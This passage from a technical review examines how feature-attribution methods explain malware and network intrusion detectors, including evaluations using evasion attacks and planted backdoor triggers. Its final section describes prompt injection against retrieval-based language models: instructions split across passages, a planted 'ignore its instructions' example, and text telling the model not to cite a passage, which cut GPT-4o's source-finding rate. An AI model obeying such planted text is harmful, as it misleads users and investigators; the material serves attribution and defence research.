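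There is little evidence about what practitioners need. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of the cases they reviewed, although most of the work was meant to help users such as analysts. The security experts whom Bhusal and colleagues consulted rated the usability of current explanations as very poor, partly because they did not fit what the experts knew. This complaint about existing lists doesn't show that the experts would have preferred pair terms.

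### How close models come to being additive

One way to measure what additive scores miss is to find the best additive approximation of a model and see how much variation is left over. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) shows that if masks keep each feature independently, the leftover share is exactly the share due to interactions. That share is 1/3 for the AND detector and 0.84 for a detector that needs five features at once.

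Many trained models score much better than these toy examples. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) decomposes 35 regression models, each trained on a different tabular dataset. In the median model, single-feature curves account for 95% of the variance in the predictions, pairs for 5.7% and larger groups for 0.8%.

But terms that explain a small share of the variance can greatly affect accuracy. Dropping the terms for larger groups raised the prediction error by only 4.1% in the median task, but it multiplied the error by about 21 on one task and by about 13 on a video transcoding task. An accurate model's errors are so small that a term worth 1% of the variance can be larger than all of them. The problem is worse in security because attacks are rare. A rule that fires on one connection in 100,000 contributes almost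 nothing to the variance over all traffic, yet its alerts are the ones analysts want explained.

Other measurements are less favourable to single-feature scores. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), single-feature and pair terms together reproduce more than 80% of the variation on every dataset, across four kinds of model. This supports short explanations, but they may need to include pairs. In an education study, *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), single-feature terms account for 67.7% of the variance and one pair for another 6.6%. The remaining 25.7% may include effects of correlation as well as interactions. For language models, however, *Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports that prompt cues have largely additive effects on the log-odds of the output.

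Bordt and von Luxburg measured interaction differently, as the average number of features per term, weighted by each term's magnitude. For an app with both permissions, this would be 1 for the averaging detector, 4/3 for OR and 2 for AND. They calculated it for four kinds of classifier on four small datasets. Purely additive models were fairly accurate, although on the harder datasets at least one model with interactions usually did slightly better. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which use the labels of the most similar training examples, had far more interaction than the additive models but tended to be less accurate.

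Near-additivity therefore depends on the trained model as well as the task. Two detectors with the same accuracy can differ widely in how additive they are, and a deployed network may use interactions that the task doesn't require. These studies used census, credit and engineering data, so they cannot show how additive a particular malware detector is.

### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues' comparison, published in 2020, shows how much the computation matters. They rebuilt four neural-network systems:

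- **Drebin+** detects malicious Android apps from features such as permissions, suspicious function calls and network addresses.
- **Mimicus+** detects malicious PDF files from the same 135 binary features as LEMNA's detector.
- **DAMD** detects malicious Android apps from their raw instructions, of which there can be half a million.
- **VulDeePecker** looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, in snippets of 50 tokens.

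They explained each system with six methods. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP only query the model, and LIME and LEMNA used 500 masks per input. The other three need access to the network. Gradients takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input, and Integrated Gradients also takes slopes along the path from the baseline to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the units in each layer so that the total stays the same.

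The main test removes the highest-scoring feature, then the next highest as well, and so on, recording the network's output for the original class after each step. If the scores are good, the output falls quickly. Warnecke and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
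| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

The methods that only query the model did worst on DAMD, where removing their top features barely changed the output. A regression with 500 masks and many thousands of instructions has far more unknowns than data points, so the result would be poor even if the detector were perfectly additive.

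Repeated runs point to the same problem. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same inputs and compared the top ten features, or the top 50 for DAMD. Among LIME, LEMNA and SHAP, the highest overlap between runs was LIME's 48% on Drebin+. On DAMD, the three methods' overlaps were only 4%, 1.6% and 0.7%. The other three methods use no random numbers, so they gave the same list every time.

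More careful sampling can reduce this noise. *GLIME* traces much of LIME's instability to masks with tiny weights, which let the penalty term dominate the fit. It instead draws masks in proportion to their weights, so few queries go to masks that barely affect the fit. One version converges to the same scores as LIME with far fewer masks. Users would get stable scores sooner, but any two detectors that LIME cannot distinguish with unlimited masks would still get the same scores.

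Later studies also favour methods with access to the neural network's internals. Bhusal and colleagues tested explanations for log analysis, malware detection and manipulated-image detection. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline. It also ranked first in Kalakoti and colleagues' tests on network alerts. But the version of SHAP they used also reads the neural network's internals, so its lower ranking is little evidence about query-only methods.

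*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* is more critical of feature scores in general. It finds that different methods and training settings produce inconsistent lists of scores, and concludes that these have no tangible use in security. It recommends decision trees, which performed as well as deep networks on two intrusion datasets. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions that must all hold, so it shows the combination of features behind a decision. This is good advice for choosing a new detector, but it doesn't help explain an existing one.

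### Benign apps that no mask makes malicious

A surrogate can also fail when nearly all the masks get the same label. Warnecke and colleagues found that a regression needs at least about 5% of the masks, or 25 out of 500, to get the opposite label. Only 31% of the benign apps in Drebin+ reached that level, compared with 97% of the malicious apps. Their appendix gives the benign figure as 24% in one place and 33% in another, but most benign apps fell short by any of these figures.

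The difference arises because these masks can only remove features. A few features make an app malicious, so removing them often turns a malicious app benign. A benign app usually lacks those features, and removing others does not add them. Every masked copy is then benign too, so the regression has no change in output to attribute to any feature. In one case, SHAP gave every feature of a benign app a score of zero.

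The toy AND detector shows the extreme case. An app with neither permission is identical to all of its masked copies, so even unlimited queries return only zeros. A surrogate with pair terms would fail too. Fixing this requires a different baseline, such as values from known malicious apps, which would show which additions make the detector label the app malicious. Fitting the surrogate to probabilities might also help when masking changes the output slightly without changing the label, but a very confident network's output may barely change.

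### Integrated Gradients cannot separate AND from OR either

Integrated Gradients came first in the removal test, yet it also reports one score per feature. Its formula is

$$r_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. Calculating a slope requires a function that is also defined between 0 and 1. The simplest one that matches AND is $f = x_1x_2$. For an app with both permissions and a baseline of 0, the slope in $x_1$ at step $\alpha$ is $\alpha$, and the integral is 1/2. By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 1/2. For OR, $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, the slope is $1-\alpha$ and both scores are again 1/2. The averaging detector gives 1/2 and 1/2 as well.

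Integrated Gradients and SHAP give identical scores in all three cases, yet they are at opposite ends of the table, 0.39 apart. Additivity alone therefore cannot explain the gap. Random error, failed fits and a shortage of masks are more likely causes. Access to the network does not fully explain the gap either, since Gradients has that access and did slightly worse on average than LIME.

The comparison supports computing additive scores better, but it does not show that interactions are unimportant. All six methods report one score per feature, so none could have benefited from information about which features work together.

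Integrated Gradients has its own weakness, because its scores depend on inputs that cannot exist. The function $x_1^2x_2$ also matches AND on every real app, but its scores are 2/3 and 1/3. The difference comes entirely from the function's values on impossible inputs, such as an app with half of each permission.

An organisation that can only query a detector can still use these methods indirectly. Warnecke and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ and applied LRP to these copies. The top ten features matched those from the original network about 70% of the time for Drebin+ and 55% for Mimicus+. The researchers considered this approach a good alternative to LIME and SHAP, although they assumed an unlimited number of queries.

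### What the removal test leaves out

The removal test uses only the order of the scores. It removes the top features together and never asks which of them interact.

Suppose a detector flags an app if it reads texts and sends data, or if it records calls and hides its icon. In an app that does all four things, each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/4. Removing one feature from each pair stops the alert, but removing both features of the same pair does not, because the other pair is still complete. Two of the six ways to choose two features therefore fail, and the scores don't distinguish them from the four that work. Pair terms would, so a method that used them to choose which features to remove could do better on a removal test.

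A removal curve for a single app contains some information about interactions. If the model combines two features with AND, the output drops after the first is removed, but with OR it drops only after both are. Warnecke and colleagues average the curves over many inputs, which hides this difference. For one alert, an analyst could get the curve for the top ten features with ten extra queries. A flat stretch at the start would suggest that the features can replace one another or that the ranking is wrong.

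### Masks that no network traffic could match

Network data create a different problem. Intrusion detectors often take as input a connection's protocol and its counts of TCP flags, markers such as SYN that occur only in TCP traffic. A method that changes these features independently can produce a UDP connection with SYN flags. The training data contain no such connection, so nothing in training determined how the detector should respond to it.

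Suppose an analyst wants to explain an alert for a TCP connection with a SYN flag, and the baseline is a UDP connection without one.

| TCP | SYN flag | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | $u$ (impossible connection) |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

The Shapley values are $0.75 - u/2$ for TCP and $0.25 + u/2$ for the flag. If $u$ is 0, TCP gets 0.75 and the flag 0.25, and if $u$ is 1, the scores are reversed. The ranking therefore depends on a connection that cannot occur, and better sampling of the same masks would only estimate these scores more precisely.

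The second difference is $0.5 - u$, so it too can be positive, negative or zero for detectors that agree on all possible traffic. *Position* (2026), which treats explanation as a problem of causality, similarly criticises LIME because its surrogate can capture arbitrary behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

An adversary can exploit this. According to Warnecke and colleagues, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that masks often differ so much from real data that a program can recognise them. Someone who wants to hide a biased model can then send real inputs to it and masks to a harmless model, which LIME and SHAP will describe instead. Warnecke and colleagues add that LEMNA is open to the same attack, but that an attacker would need control over how the system classifies masks, which is difficult to gain in practice.

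Several methods try to use more realistic inputs. MAPLE, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it, fits its linear surrogate to real training examples and uses a tree ensemble to decide which ones count as close. Other methods keep Shapley values but account for correlations between features. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) changes how SHAP samples correlated features. *HiFi-XAI* models feature dependence before it calculates Shapley values. On five intrusion detectors, removing its top features had more impact than removing those of SHAP and LIME.

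But realistic values can give credit to features that the detector ignores. The earlier malware detector uses byte entropy and ignores a correlated byte-frequency count. If the correlation is perfect, the count determines the entropy, so a method that fills in absent features with values that fit the present ones gives each half the credit. KernelSHAP would correctly give the count a score of zero. Bordt and von Luxburg show that when filled-in values depend on the present ones, SHAP is certain to recover an additive model only if the features are independent. So a method can either describe the model on impossible inputs or stay close to real data and mix the data's correlations into the scores.

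### CoLIME keeps correlated features together

In *CoLIME with 2D Copulas for Reliable Local Explanations on Imbalanced Network Data*, Bacevicius, Sutiene and colleagues (2025) changed only how LIME generates its samples.

1. Find pairs of features with a strong rank correlation.
2. Fit a copula to each pair. A copula is a function that describes how two features vary together, separately from how each one is distributed.
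3. Draw joint values for the pair near the original connection, and change all other features independently, as LIME does.
4. Query the detector and fit the usual weighted linear surrogate.

The tests of CoLIME used random forests and XGBoost models, two kinds of tree ensemble, on two network traffic datasets. Fidelity is the surrogate's $R^2$. Stability is the number of features two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either run.

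| Traffic and detector | LIME fidelity | CoLIME fidelity | LIME stability | CoLIME stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017/2018, random forest | 0.112 | 0.168 | 0.765 | 0.807 |
| CIC-IDS2017/2018, XGBoost | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.730 | 0.758 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.581 | 0.592 |

Bacevicius and colleagues report these as fidelity gains of 22% to 60%, but the starting values are very low. Even in the best case, the surrogate leaves 83% of the variation in the detector's output unexplained. CoLIME also protects only the feature pairs it selects, such as destination port and minimum segment size, so a sample could still combine UDP with TCP flags.

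Some of the gain could come from easier questions instead of better answers. Suppose masks keep each permission half the time, and the two permissions have a correlation of $\rho$ across the masks. The best additive surrogate for AND, or for OR, then has

$$R^2 = \frac{2}{3-\rho}$$

This is 0.67 for independent masks and 0.91 for a correlation of 0.8, roughly the strength of the pairs that Bacevicius and colleagues chose as examples. With a correlation of 1, the fit is perfect because there are no masks with only one of the two permissions, which are the masks that distinguish AND from OR. Keeping correlated features together therefore makes the samples more realistic but also hides interactions between those features. Bacevicius and colleagues measure each method's fidelity on its own samples, so we cannot separate the two effects from their results.

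Changing the surrogate had a much larger effect than changing the samples. Replacing the linear function with a nearest-neighbour model raised fidelity to at least 0.584, but fitting took more than 30 times as long as with the other surrogates. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, found an even larger gap. A linear surrogate for an XGBoost detector had an $R^2$ as low as 0.047, while decision-tree surrogates often came close to 1.

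Two things other than interactions could explain this gap. Tree-based detectors use thresholds, such as "more than 1,000 packets", and a straight line fits a threshold badly even when only one feature is involved. A decision tree can memorise the samples it was fitted to, and Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene do not describe testing it on separate samples. They also explained only three connections per detector.

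Neither study tried a surrogate with one flexible curve per feature, which would help separate these causes. If it matched the detector on new samples, the linear surrogate would have failed because of thresholds, and single-feature scores would be adequate. If adding pair terms to it improved the match, the detector would have interactions in that region.

A simpler check works for a single alert. If each of the top ten features is either kept or set to its baseline, it takes only two values, so a straight line can represent any effect it has on its own. Running the detector on all 1,024 possible masks then gives the exact share of the variation in its output that no additive explanation can reproduce. At a share of 0.02, the ten scores would describe the detector well on those masks, but at 0.84, as in the five-feature example, they would describe it poorly, however precisely they were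 computed.

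## Finding the features behind attacks on malware and network detectors

When researchers alter an attack to evade a detector, they know which features they changed. They can explain the new output with LIME or SHAP and count how often the changed features rank highest. Other researchers plant a known trigger in a model and check whether explanations find it. None of the studies below varied how strongly the features interact, so they show how often explanations miss the right features, but not how many of those misses occur because the explanations are additive.

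### An audit on four network datasets

The most detailed of these studies is the 2026 audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues. They trained a neural network, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four public network traffic datasets (NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018). They explained every detector twice, once with standard masks and once with masks that obey the rules of network traffic.

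Some of the rules concern single values, such as that a duration cannot be negative and a connection has exactly one protocol. Others concern several features at once. The longest packet must be at least as long as the average one, TCP flags must be zero if the connection doesn't use TCP, and a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

1. Draw a protocol at random, in proportion to its frequency in the training data.
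2. Draw each categorical feature from training connections with that protocol, and add random noise to the numerical features.
3. Repair whatever still breaks a rule, for example by setting TCP flags to zero in a UDP connection.
4. Query the detector and fit the same weighted linear surrogate as standard LIME.

Step 2 draws the features separately, so a mask can satisfy every rule and still describe a connection that never occurs. The version of SHAP that applies the rules fills in absent features from harmless connections in the training data. KernelSHAP then repairs the masks, but the versions of SHAP that use a model's internals do not.

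El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if two detectors agree on all inputs that obey the rules, a method that queries only such inputs explains both identically. The first query is the same for both detectors, so the answer is the same, so the next query is the same, and so on. Restricting queries this way keeps explanations from depending on impossible connections, but it does not help with AND and OR, which disagree on possible apps and still get the same additive scores.

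For the recovery test, the researchers attacked the neural network with two standard gradient-based methods, then repaired the altered connections to obey the rules. At a medium attack strength, the network misclassified 51.5% and 58.8% of the repaired connections under the two methods, counting only those it had classified correctly before the attack. The researchers then compared the highest-scoring features with the features that the attack had changed.

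| Method | Top feature was a changed one | Overlap for top three | Average rank of changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.064 | 0.200 | 73.0 |
| SHAP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 123.0 |
| LIME, rule-respecting | 0.152 | 0.384 | 41.2 |
| SHAP, rule-respecting | 0.038 | 0.122 | 87.5 |

Rule-respecting LIME is still additive, but its top feature was a changed one more than twice as often as ordinary LIME's, so part of LIME's failure came from its masks. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repair together, so either could be responsible. The gain for SHAP is harder to interpret because they do not report which version of SHAP they used on the neural network. If that version used the network's internals, it used no repaired masks, and the whole gain came from the harmless reference connections.

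It is also unclear how well random guessing would do. The attacks may change any feature, and gradient attacks often change nearly all of them slightly. If every slight change counted, a random pick would almost always be right, so the test must count only some of them, and the paper does not define which. The average ranks are also odd. Elsewhere in the paper, pruning with LIME removes 59.1% of the features and leaves 42.7 on average, which implies a little over 100 features per dataset. A random ordering would then put a changed feature at about rank 52 on average, well ahead of LIME's 73. SHAP's 123 is higher than the estimated number of features, so either that estimate is too low or the ranks were averaged in a way the paper does not describe.

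El-Mahmoud and colleagues regard the improved rates as a useful cue for investigators, but not as a basis for automated responses. The rule-respecting masks are also slower: on the neural network, LIME took 1.7 seconds per explanation with them, compared with 92 milliseconds with standard masks.

### A changed feature need not get the top score

A recovery rate near zero doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because even a perfect explanation of an additive detector can get zero. Suppose a detector computes $3x_1 + 3x_2$ and raises an alert above 3.5. A connection with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.3$ has a total of 3.6. The attacker lowers $x_2$ to 0.2, which reduces the total to 3.3 and avoids the alert. With a baseline of 0, the exact Shapley values are now 2.7 for $x_1$ and 0.6 for $x_2$, so the top feature is $x_1$, which the attacker didn't change.

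SHAP scores the effect of moving a feature all the way from its baseline to its current value, but a small attack covers only the last part of that distance. This may partly explain SHAP's 0.000 result, although the audit does not test it.

Comparing the scores before and after the attack is a better test. In this example, the score of $x_1$ stays at 2.7 and the score of $x_2$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so the comparison correctly identifies $x_2$. It can also reveal interactions. Suppose an app reads texts and sends data, and its author removes the permission to send data.

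| Shapley values (reads texts, sends data) | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| After the change | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Change in the score for reading texts | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |

The app still reads texts, but its score for reading texts changes under the AND and OR detectors. If a detector is additive and the baseline stays fixed, only the features that the attacker changed can get new exact Shapley values. With two features, the unchanged feature's score changes by minus half the second difference. A defender who has both the original and the modified sample can therefore distinguish the additive, AND and OR detectors, which is impossible from a single SHAP explanation.

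El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared feature scores before and after the attack, but they reduced each comparison to a single similarity value, so it does not show which features' scores changed. For SHAP, the similarity fell from 0.695 at the weakest attack to 0.038 at the strongest.

### Repeatability and faithfulness

The audit also measured whether LIME selects the same top features when it is run again. On UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, standard LIME had a perfect overlap of 1.0 for all three detectors. With rule-respecting masks, the overlap fell to between 0.39 and 0.86, averaging 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this drop because it means a perfectly repeatable explanation can depend on how LIME draws its masks.

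On the other two datasets, by contrast, rule-respecting masks made LIME more repeatable in all six cases, raising the average overlap from 0.31 to 0.58. Repeatability was about the same on both pairs of datasets with these masks, but either perfect or very poor with the standard ones. A perfect score is surprising for a method that samples at random, though a fixed random seed would produce one. The paper does not report its seeds.

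A separate faithfulness test replaced the top features with their average values and checked whether features with larger scores caused larger drops in the detector's output. For the neural network, LIME's average correlation was 0.28 with standard masks and −0.07 with rule-respecting masks, even though the rule-respecting masks had made LIME better at finding changed features. But replacing features with averages can also break the rules, for instance by giving a UDP connection a fraction of a TCP flag, so this test partly measures the detector's behaviour on impossible traffic.

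### Features with large rank gaps

In an appendix, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compare LIME's feature ranking with a ranking by interaction values, computed from 5,000 samples per dataset. The two rankings differ by 71 places for the protocol feature on UNSW-NB15 and by 70 places for the variation in the length of returning packets on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

These gaps do not show that LIME overlooked features that matter only in combination. El-Mahmoud and colleagues warn that the interaction statistic supports only a descriptive comparison, since they do not specify how they aggregated and normalised it. They also selected these two examples from many features. Even with a well-defined statistic, a gap would not be an error, because a feature with a large effect of its own and no interactions should rank high in LIME and low in the interaction list.

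The overall correlation between LIME and the interaction statistic is also inconsistent. For the neural network, it is −0.535 on NSL-KDD but between 0.280 and 0.483 on the other three datasets. The statistic is higher for the neural network than for the random forest on all four datasets, by 2% to 60%, but this does not show that the network has stronger interactions, because the values have no common normalisation.

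Another of the audit's tests, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, comes closest to checking whether explanations find the several features behind an attack. For each type of attack, the researchers listed six to eight features that ought to reveal it, and measured how many of them appeared among an explanation's top 15. The best method found 63% of the list for password guessing over SSH, 59% for bots and 40% for password guessing over FTP. Each figure is for the method that did best on that attack, so a team that had to choose one method in advance would do worse. Rule-respecting LIME averaged only 6.4% on the neural network, whereas 15 features picked at random from the dataset's 80 or so would cover roughly 19% of a list.

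That result does not necessarily count against LIME, because a detector may be accurate without using the features that experts expect. The same caution applies to Kalakoti and colleagues' comparison with analysts' choices.

### Earlier tests on modified malware

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, used altered samples to study the attacks more than the explanations. Their three datasets were EMBER, a collection of handwritten digits, and a record of what 40,000 Windows programs did in a sandbox, with each program described by 1,549 binary features such as system calls. They added features to malicious samples until the detector classified them as harmless. They then used LIME to explain the new outputs for malware and SHAP to explain those for digits.

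Their score is the share of changed features that, according to the explanation, push the output away from the correct label. If the share is half or less, they call the correlation between the changes and the explanation low. On average across eight models, 45% of the altered samples had low correlation, but the figure differed greatly between datasets.

| Data and model | Low correlation | Low correlation when explanations guided the changes |
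|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, neural network | 65% | 8% |
| Sandbox, logistic regression | 65% | 4% |
| Sandbox, random forest | 64% | 51% |
| Sandbox, extra trees | 67% | 52% |
| Sandbox, single decision tree | 33% | 1% |
| EMBER, LightGBM | 5% | 0.4% |
| EMBER, neural network | 3% | 2% |
| Digits, neural network | 56% | 36% |

Interactions cannot be the main reason for these figures, because logistic regression did as badly as the neural network. Logistic regression adds up one term per feature and converts the total to a probability, so whether a feature pushes towards "malicious" or "harmless" never depends on the other features. The single decision tree, which works entirely by combining conditions, had the lowest rate of the five sandbox models.

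More likely, many of the added features did not help the attack, and an explanation that marks them as unhelpful is correct. Amich and Eshete mostly interpret their result this way, and the last column supports them. When they used explanations to choose which features to change, low correlation nearly disappeared for three of the five sandbox models. This evidence is partly circular, because they used the same explanation method to choose the changes and to evaluate them. But the detectors' accuracy under attack also fell by another 13.4 percentage points on average, so the scores must have contained real information about single features. Amich and Eshete suggest that LIME's linearity may explain the poor results for random forests and extra trees, but they did not test this.

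In *PhilaeX* (2022), Lu and Thing tested whether explanations identify permissions added to Android malware. They took 11,110 apps from the Drebin collection, half of them malicious, and used 7,442 of them to train two detectors, a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary and the language model BERT. They then altered 200 malicious apps to produce about 500 samples for each detector, adding only permissions so that the malware would still work.

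Lu and Thing counted an explanation as good if it gave positive scores to a large enough share of the added permissions. A positive score means that the permission pushed the output towards "harmless". They tried different thresholds for this share. For the support vector machine, nearly all of PhilaeX's explanations were good at thresholds below 40%, and PhilaeX beat LIME and SHAP in that range. They show the LIME and SHAP results only as curves, without exact numbers.

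This test is easy to pass, since a method that gave every feature a positive score would get 100%. PhilaeX has an advantage because it selects features that individually push towards the model's output. It then fits a ridge regression, so its explanations are additive, like those of the other methods. Lu and Thing suspect that results were weaker for BERT because BERT relies more on combinations of features. But they explained BERT through a second support vector machine trained to imitate it, so the test provides little evidence about interactions inside BERT.

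### Planted triggers

Planting a trigger gives researchers more control over why a model produces an output. They add a fixed pattern to some training examples and label those examples with a class of their choice. The trained model outputs that class when the pattern is present and otherwise behaves normally. A good explanation of such an output should highlight the pattern.

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tried this on 36 image classifiers with seven explanation methods, using 100 test images. Each trigger was a small patch. They measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the patch, and how often replacing the highlighted area with the original pixels restored the correct label. LIME did best on the second measure. For the 18 models with several triggers, it had the highest or joint-highest rate on 14, and often restored every label. Larger patches were harder,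 and on one network LIME's rate fell from 98% to 60% as the patch grew from 20 to 60 pixels wide.

The two measures can give very different results. For patches that differed in shape and sat in the corner of the image, LIME's overlap was only 0.17 or 0.18 on all three network types, but replacing the highlighted area restored every label. The area may have been far too large, or the network may have needed the whole patch, so that removing any part of it restored the label. In the second case, a perfect recovery rate would not show that LIME had found everything that mattered.

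A patch is also a single compact object, and the scoring method draws one box around everything highlighted, so it cannot test whether an explanation finds separate features that work together.

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, came closer to that. They planted a trigger in a PDF malware detector, using a combination of four of the 135 binary features that never occurred in the original files. The detector classified every malicious file with the trigger as harmless, while its accuracy on ordinary files stayed at 99.56%. They also planted triggers in an Android malware detector and in a neural network that detects vulnerable code.

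They scored explanations with three tests rather than by the share of the trigger found. The first saves copies of the network while it is learning the trigger. Its score is the correlation, across those copies, between the probability of the planted label and the share of the trigger among the top 10% of features. The second uses the finished network and adds the trigger piece by piece. The third has no trigger and checks whether explanations stabilize as training does.

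On the PDF detector, a simple gradient method averaged 0.66 over the three tests, and a variant of Integrated Gradients that adds noise and squares the gradients averaged 0.63. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did not do well there, although it was among the best methods on most other data. LIME and KernelSHAP were generally worse than methods with access to the neural network's internals on text, code and Android instructions. He and colleagues show the PDF results for LIME and KernelSHAP only in a chart.

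A method can have a high correlation without finding all four features. If its coverage of the trigger rises from zero to one feature in step with the planted label's probability, it gets the same score as a method whose coverage rises from zero to four. The detector may also assign the planted label to a file with only three of the features, because nothing in its training prevents this.

Adding the trigger one feature at a time could settle that question. If the output jumps only when the fourth feature is added, the detector requires the whole combination, whereas equal steps would suggest that the features contribute separately. He and colleagues used the outputs only to grade explanations. To vary interaction strength, someone could plant the same four features in two detectors, training one to respond only to the full set and the other in proportion to the number present. They could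 then compare how well LIME and SHAP recover the features from each. By the calculation for detectors that need $k$ features, 500 coin-flip masks would contain the full set about 31 times, so LIME should be able to list the features in both detectors.

Their experiments also cast doubt on tests that remove the top features. For one piece of vulnerable code, deleting the 20% of words with the highest Integrated Gradients scores lowered the detector's output by 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Removal creates inputs unlike the training data, and the output can drop for that reason alone. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses planted triggers, because the right answer is otherwise unknown.

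### What wrong explanations can cost a detection team

An operator may block one of two redundant indicators and believe that the attack is over. Suppose a detector flags a connection if it goes to a suspicious address or uses an unusual port, and an attack does both. SHAP gives each a score of 1/2, as it would if the detector required both. If the operator blocks only the port, the attacker can still reach the same address through an ordinary one. This risk is inferred from the mathematics, as none of these studies tracked a blocking rule in use. Lin and colleagues observed something similar in images. In one case they replaced almost the entire trigger, and the few remaining pixels still caused the wrong label.

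A common quality check, sufficiency, would not catch this mistake. It tests whether the top features are enough to reproduce the detector's output, so if either of two indicators is enough for an alert, a list that contains only one of them passes. *rCamInspector* (2025), a study of detectors that recognise hidden cameras from their network traffic, reports a perfect sufficiency score of 1.00 for both LIME and SHAP and concludes that the explanations are reliable and trustworthy.

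An analyst may also dismiss a feature that matters only in combination. A failed login is usually innocent, so the analyst may ignore it if its score is low, even if the detector would not have fired without it. This too is an inference, since no study here recorded analysts doing so. There is some evidence of a related harm when teams permanently drop low-scoring features to make a detector smaller. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used rule-respecting SHAP on the neural network to remove 85.3% of the features, and the retrained detectors' F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell by a median of 0.68 percentage points. When they used rule-respecting LIME to remove 84.3%, F1 fell by 4.27 points. They evidently removed features that the detectors needed when they relied on LIME's ranking, but the experiment does not show whether those features mattered alone or together.

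Developers also run a different risk, repairing a model based on the wrong feature. He and colleagues trained an image classifier on planes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted onto bedrooms. It recognised 90% of the backgrounds without any object but only 58% of the objects without a background, so it was relying mainly on the scenery. The noise-averaging variant of Integrated Gradients marked the background, and its scores had a similarity of 0.81 with the correct region. Ordinary Integrated Gradients also marked the plane and reached only 0.25. A developer who trusted the ordinary version might collect more pictures of planes when the model needed more varied backgrounds.

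He and colleagues did not carry out either repair, so the wasted effort is inferred, as it is for network detectors. In the 2026 audit, standard LIME's top feature was not one of the counted changes in about 94% of cases, so a team that retrained its detector against that feature alone would usually fail to address the attacker's actual changes.

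## Finding injected text behind a language model's output

Chatbots and AI agents often answer questions from documents they retrieve, such as web pages, emails or entries in a company database. An attacker who can edit some of those documents can influence the answer. The planted text can be an instruction to the language model (prompt injection) or false information that the model repeats (knowledge corruption). Once someone notices a harmful or false answer, an investigator wants to know which passages produced it.

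An attacker can also interfere when an investigator asks the language model to cite its sources. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, asked GPT-4o to name the five passages behind false answers. On one set of questions, it found 88% of the planted passages, but only 50% when the planted text included "Do not cite this passage".

Additive explanations need little adapting for this task. Each passage is a feature, masking deletes some passages from the context, and the output is the probability that the model repeats its original answer. Masked inputs are more realistic here than in network data, because the model could plausibly receive a shorter set of documents.

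### Redundant copies and split instructions

Suppose an attacker plants a false claim in five passages, and any one of them is enough to produce the false answer. Deleting one doesn't change the answer because four remain, so single removal gives all five a score of 0. Shapley values divide the credit equally, as they do for OR, so each passage gets 0.2.

An attacker can also split an instruction across two passages. In an example from the TracLLM paper, one passage gives Bob's favourite phrase as "Pwned!" and the other tells the model to ignore its instructions and output Bob's favourite phrase. The attack needs both passages, so deleting either one stops it.

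| | Single removal | Passage alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages, any one is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Five passages, all needed | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Two passages, both needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The "passage alone" method gives the model one passage at a time and records the probability of the answer. It misses instructions split across passages, and removing one passage at a time misses redundant copies. Shapley values identify the planted passages in every row, but they are the same for five copies of an instruction as for one instruction split into five parts, as with the port-scan signs.

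### A linear surrogate for sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to this task, usually with sentences as features. Its masks keep each sentence half the time. The linear surrogate, fitted with a Lasso penalty, predicts the log-odds of the original answer, $\log(p/(1-p))$, instead of its probability $p$.

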